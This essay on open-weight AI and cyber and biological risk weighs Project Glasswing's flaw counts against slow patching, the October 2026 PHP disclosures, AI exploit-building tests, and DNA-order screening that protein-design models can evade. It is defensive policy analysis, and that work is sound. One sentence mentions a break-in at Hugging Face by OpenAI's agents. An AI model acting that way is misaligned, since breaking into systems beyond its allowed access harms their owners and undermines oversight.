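| Defence | AI tools that find flaws, networks for sharing warnings | Clean indoor air, respirators |
| Remedy | Spare systems, rapid repair plans, compensation | Early detection of outbreaks, vaccines, treatments |

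Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. Defences that halve all three cut the harm to an eighth. But if an open-weight model then leads to ten times as many attempts, the harm ends up 25% higher than it was originally.

### Early access for defenders

The leading companies argue that their stronger models can help protect everyone from hackers. For that to work, defenders have to get the models before attackers do, someone has to write and install fixes for the flaws they find, and most systems have to be fixable.

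Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. The project had about 50 partners in May, mostly organisations that build or maintain software much of the internet depends on. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that it later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

OpenAI had started a similar programme two months earlier (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it named the first participants, who ranged from open-source security teams to large companies and public institutions (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). In May it began a limited preview of a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). In June it let approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 in the products they provide to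 customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). That could help a small business that would never qualify for the programme itself.

Some defenders got access first, and within about a month they had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

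### From a flaw to a fix

The results for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, are much less encouraging. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated as serious. Security firms and Anthropic staff had carefully checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 91% were real, but rated only 62% as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

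In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) followed up on the project nearly five months after its launch. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. The table compares figures from the two dates for flaws of all severities. The first column's figures for reports and fixes come from the Cloud Security Alliance.

| | 22 May | Nearly five months after launch |
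|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 in Anthropic's ledger, 421 on its dashboard |

Even by the higher count, maintainers fixed only about 324 flaws in roughly 15 weeks, or 22 a week. If half of the 26,153 findings are real, fixing those at that pace would take more than eleven years. The true share is uncertain. Mythos reported five findings in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and only one was a real vulnerability. If the same share of all the findings is real, fixing those would still take nearly five years.

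In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic had reasons for the low number of fixes in May. Developers customarily have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details, and some fix flaws without announcing it. Several maintainers had also asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Those reasons explain less of the low number after nearly five months, and the difference between Anthropic's ledger and its dashboard supports Schneier's complaint about unexplained figures.

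Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A long list of unfixed flaws is less alarming if many are minor, although maintainers still have to read the reports to find out which are urgent.

Companies can repair their own software faster than software that depends on outside volunteers. Customers used Anthropic's Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks because they could change their own code without waiting. The shortage is in capacity to fix flaws and get the fixes installed. In its announcement of Glasswing's expansion, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to this work.

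### A patch also helps attackers

Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program and attack everyone who has not updated yet. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* describes tests of how well AI can turn patches into exploits. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits by itself from 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, each giving a limited account full control of the machine.

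An attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But building the exploit, which used to need the rarest expertise, is now much easier, and GLM-5.3, an open model, can do it. Defenders therefore have to install a fix before attackers can build an exploit from it, even if they met the original deadline set by the diffusion gap. In September, attackers exploited a critical flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code, one day after it was disclosed (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*).

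Few organisations can update everything in a day. They usually test a patch first, because it may break something else. Skipping the test may cause the kind of failure they were trying to prevent.

### The disclosures of October 2026

Two critical flaws in the programming language PHP show how the process can go wrong even when defenders find the problem first. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and by some estimates more than 70% of websites use PHP.

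The PHP Foundation had known about one of the bugs since an audit in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). At the time, nobody knew how to use it to take over a server, and each possible fix risked breaking other software or slowing it down. A few developers with the necessary knowledge started working on the bug and stopped again several times.

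On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws and made clear how dangerous they were. Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. OpenAI then led a coalition that helped PHP's maintainers and prepared protections before the announcement. Cloudflare, for example, can block some attacks before they reach a website that has not yet installed the patch.

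The maintainers released their fix on 21 October, 71 days after the report. By then, Calif had accidentally published a video of its attack, and the security company Chainguard had released the fix early. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. Rumours appeared on social media only about two days before the patches, so at least one attacker seems to have learned of a flaw some other way. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits had found the same flaws in their own audits, which suggests that an attacker with similar tools could have found them too.

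Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Some operators spent that day finding out whether they ran PHP. The patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later, and Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

GitLab had a critical flaw of its own that month, in versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). Alpine Linux, which maintains a free operating system, upgraded its GitLab server, but the server remained exposed because the flaw was also in Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on. Alpine Linux discovered this after an attempted attack and had to rebuild the server, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

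According to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Outages then hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and others within a week, and reports linked them to hurried patching.

The count measures how many flaws are found, so it could double without any increase in attacks. A rise might even mean that defenders are reaching the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where better tools favour them. In November Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked. Days later Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, warned that far more flaws were coming within months and that there would be too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Torvalds sees mainly one very well-maintained project, and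 Clinton's company sells security tools, so neither is a reliable guide to software in general.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about seven months later, in November. AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5, from June, so an open-weight equivalent of the earlier Mythos Preview probably existed by November.

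An open model at Mythos's level may have existed well before then. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers GLM-5.3 the open model that reached that level. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On that timeline, the head start would have been less than five months. GLM-5.3's place on Epoch AI's cyber index suggests it may have been somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview.

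| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | 2 weeks |
| Usual wait between a patch and publication of the details | About 45 days |
| Usual limit between discovery and disclosure | 90 days |
| Report of the PHP flaws to their patch | 71 days |
| Launch of Glasswing to the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights | 143 days |
| Launch of Glasswing to the PHP patch | 197 days |
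| Launch of Glasswing to Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | About 7 months |

There was enough time to patch a single flaw. If a flaw was reported on the first day and disclosed after the full 90 days, 53 days remained to install the patch before GLM-5.3's planned release. But the PHP patch came 54 days after the planned release date, mainly because researchers did not report the full danger until August. It still came a few weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, although that does not help systems that will never receive the patch.

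The defenders' head start was therefore long enough for companies that could immediately search and repair their own code, but too short to fix most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic found.

### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign that much had changed. He expected open models to speed up existing trends in hacking rather than cause a sudden break, and thought events would soon test predictions of catastrophe.

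On 30 October he largely stood by this but wrote that he was nervous about it. He now thought "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software. He still thinks people are good at muddling through such problems and that open models help keep attack and defence in balance. He also points out that finding a flaw is only part of an attack. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, for example, GLM-5.3 built a web page that could steal a visitor's files, but a real attacker would have to get people to visit it.

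GLM-5.3's first months are limited evidence of what attackers could have done with Mythos in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had been using Mythos for almost five months. In April nobody had fixed the PHP flaws, and an attacker with Mythos might have found them while the maintainers still considered one of them a minor problem. On the other hand, maintainers had fixed only a few hundred of the flaws Anthropic had found in open-source software by September. If those flaws were as dangerous as their number suggests, an open model of similar ability should have led to more visible damage. The most likely explanation is that attackers need time and skill to turn flaws into profitable crimes, and they may not have finished.

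Lambert's prediction has so far been more accurate than warnings of immediate disaster. But it is little help in judging the effects of stronger open models, such as one that can break into a hardened network in most attempts.

### What open models and proofs can do for defenders

Open models also help people the leading companies have not approved, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face after the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated, and that seems right, because an organisation needs staff to act on what the model finds. But Cisco has released open models called Antares that search for flaws in code, and a company can run such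 tools without sending its code to anyone else.

Banning open models would therefore deprive some defenders of help, especially in countries where no organisation has access to Glasswing.

A more lasting approach is to prove that a program cannot fail in certain ways. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October that Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of this kind for 123 open-source libraries (code that many programs share). In some cases, Claude had to fix bugs first. In earlier work of this kind, experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

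A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, whereas a patch removes only one. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, it covers every point of attack of that kind, so an attacker gains nothing there by using a stronger model. But each proof has limits. One guarantees that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size. It does not protect against stolen passwords or mistakes in unverified parts of the system, and users still have to install the verified version.

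### Why biological defences have to come first

In biology, developing and deploying a defence takes much longer. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. On 2 December, nearly eleven months later, Britain authorised the first vaccine backed by a large trial. That was exceptionally fast and relied on years of earlier research into coronaviruses and messenger RNA. Manufacturing and distributing enough doses took at least another year.

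The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international foundation, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that may be too slow to stop the first wave. Suppose a virus has infected 100 people and the number doubles every five days. After 100 days, about 100 million people will have been infected. If cleaner air and respirators slow the doubling to every ten days, the total is about 100,000. Real epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, but the comparison shows how much measures that work from the first day can reduce infections before a vaccine is ready.

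Physical defences against a pandemic also need preparation. The United States has about six million commercial buildings, and installing better filters or germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in all of them within six months would mean finishing about 33,000 a day. A government can buy respirators faster, but in early 2020 hospitals ran short of simple masks within weeks because every country wanted them at once. A respirator stockpile for essential workers, like the one *Delay, Detect, Defend* proposes, therefore has to be in place before an outbreak.

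If air-cleaning systems and stockpiles take five years to prepare and open models trail the leaders by six months, the work has to start four and a half years before a leading company builds the dangerous model. No early-access programme can give defenders that much extra time. Vaccine makers don't know which virus an attacker would choose, so they can't use the six-month lag to target a particular one. They can keep factories ready, test vaccine methods against many families of viruses and plan clinical trials.

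### Screening DNA and other bottlenecks

Avoidance measures, such as screening DNA orders, could work sooner. Someone who wants to make a virus without a natural sample usually has to buy DNA, and the seller can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening software already exists, so the main task is getting every seller to use it well.

Not all DNA suppliers screen their orders yet. In a test described in 2024, Esvelt and two colleagues, with FBI approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Even if 95 out of 100 companies screened their orders perfectly, an attacker who knew the other five could buy everything from them. The hundredfold reduction in unauthorised access that *Delay, Detect, Defend* aims for therefore requires rules that cover nearly every supplier.

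Screening also has to keep up with AI. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that protein-design models could rewrite the sequences of toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its developers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the altered versions most likely to work. This is much like patching, except that a few suppliers of screening software can install an update for thousands of customers at once. Small machines that make DNA in a user's own lab would escape such checks unless manufacturers built screening into them.

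An attacker needs more than DNA. Growing a virus takes living cells, suitable equipment and practical skill that people normally learn from others in a laboratory, and the attacker would also have to find out whether the result infects people. Governments can control access to dangerous samples and require laboratories to check their staff, but they can hardly control ordinary equipment that thousands of hospitals and universities need. Each obstacle reduces the number of people who could succeed, but AI models may help most with the practical skill that used to be the hardest to acquire.

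### How much models add now

The evidence on that point is mixed. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and other groups published in 2025, expert virologists averaged 22% on practical questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

A randomised trial by the research group Active Site found much less effect on beginners who had to do the work themselves. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble part of the process of making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

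The trial is the more direct test of what a novice can do, and it counts against claims that the models of mid-2025 had removed the need for laboratory skill. But so few people finished in either group that the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. It also didn't include people who already had some training, who might gain more from a model's advice. Frontier models have improved much since then, so researchers would need to repeat the trial to know what the models of late 2026 add.

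This uncertainty does not justify waiting. A trial showing that AI gives novices strong help would probably come only after a leading company had built the model, and perhaps only months before an open version was released. Screening, clean air and respirators also protect against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so most of the money would be well spent even if AI added little to the risk.

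### Who remains unprotected

Preparation has so far favoured organisations that are already strong. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found. A village clinic may have only one part-time technician, who learns about a flaw from the news. The clinic can still benefit when a large supplier fixes its software and sends out the update automatically, which is the best argument for giving early access to the companies that maintain widely used software.

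That help doesn't reach systems that no longer get updates. In October, at least 758,000 of the 5.1 million internet addresses that ran PHP (15%) used versions that the project had stopped maintaining. Their owners can move to a newer version, put the system behind a service that filters attacks, or disconnect it. All of these cost money, and some old medical or industrial machines won't work with newer software. For such systems, spare equipment and tested backups may be more useful than another tool for finding flaws.

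Poorer states have the same problem on a larger scale. Even after Glasswing expanded to more than 15 countries, most of the world's roughly 195 countries may have had no organisation taking part. Few of those countries could hire outside experts to repair government systems before an open model arrives.

People in low-income countries would be among the last to get protection in a pandemic. At the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten of them had received a dose. Richer states have a selfish reason to pay for respirators and early detection in these countries, because the longer an outbreak spreads unnoticed, the more chances it has to cross a border.
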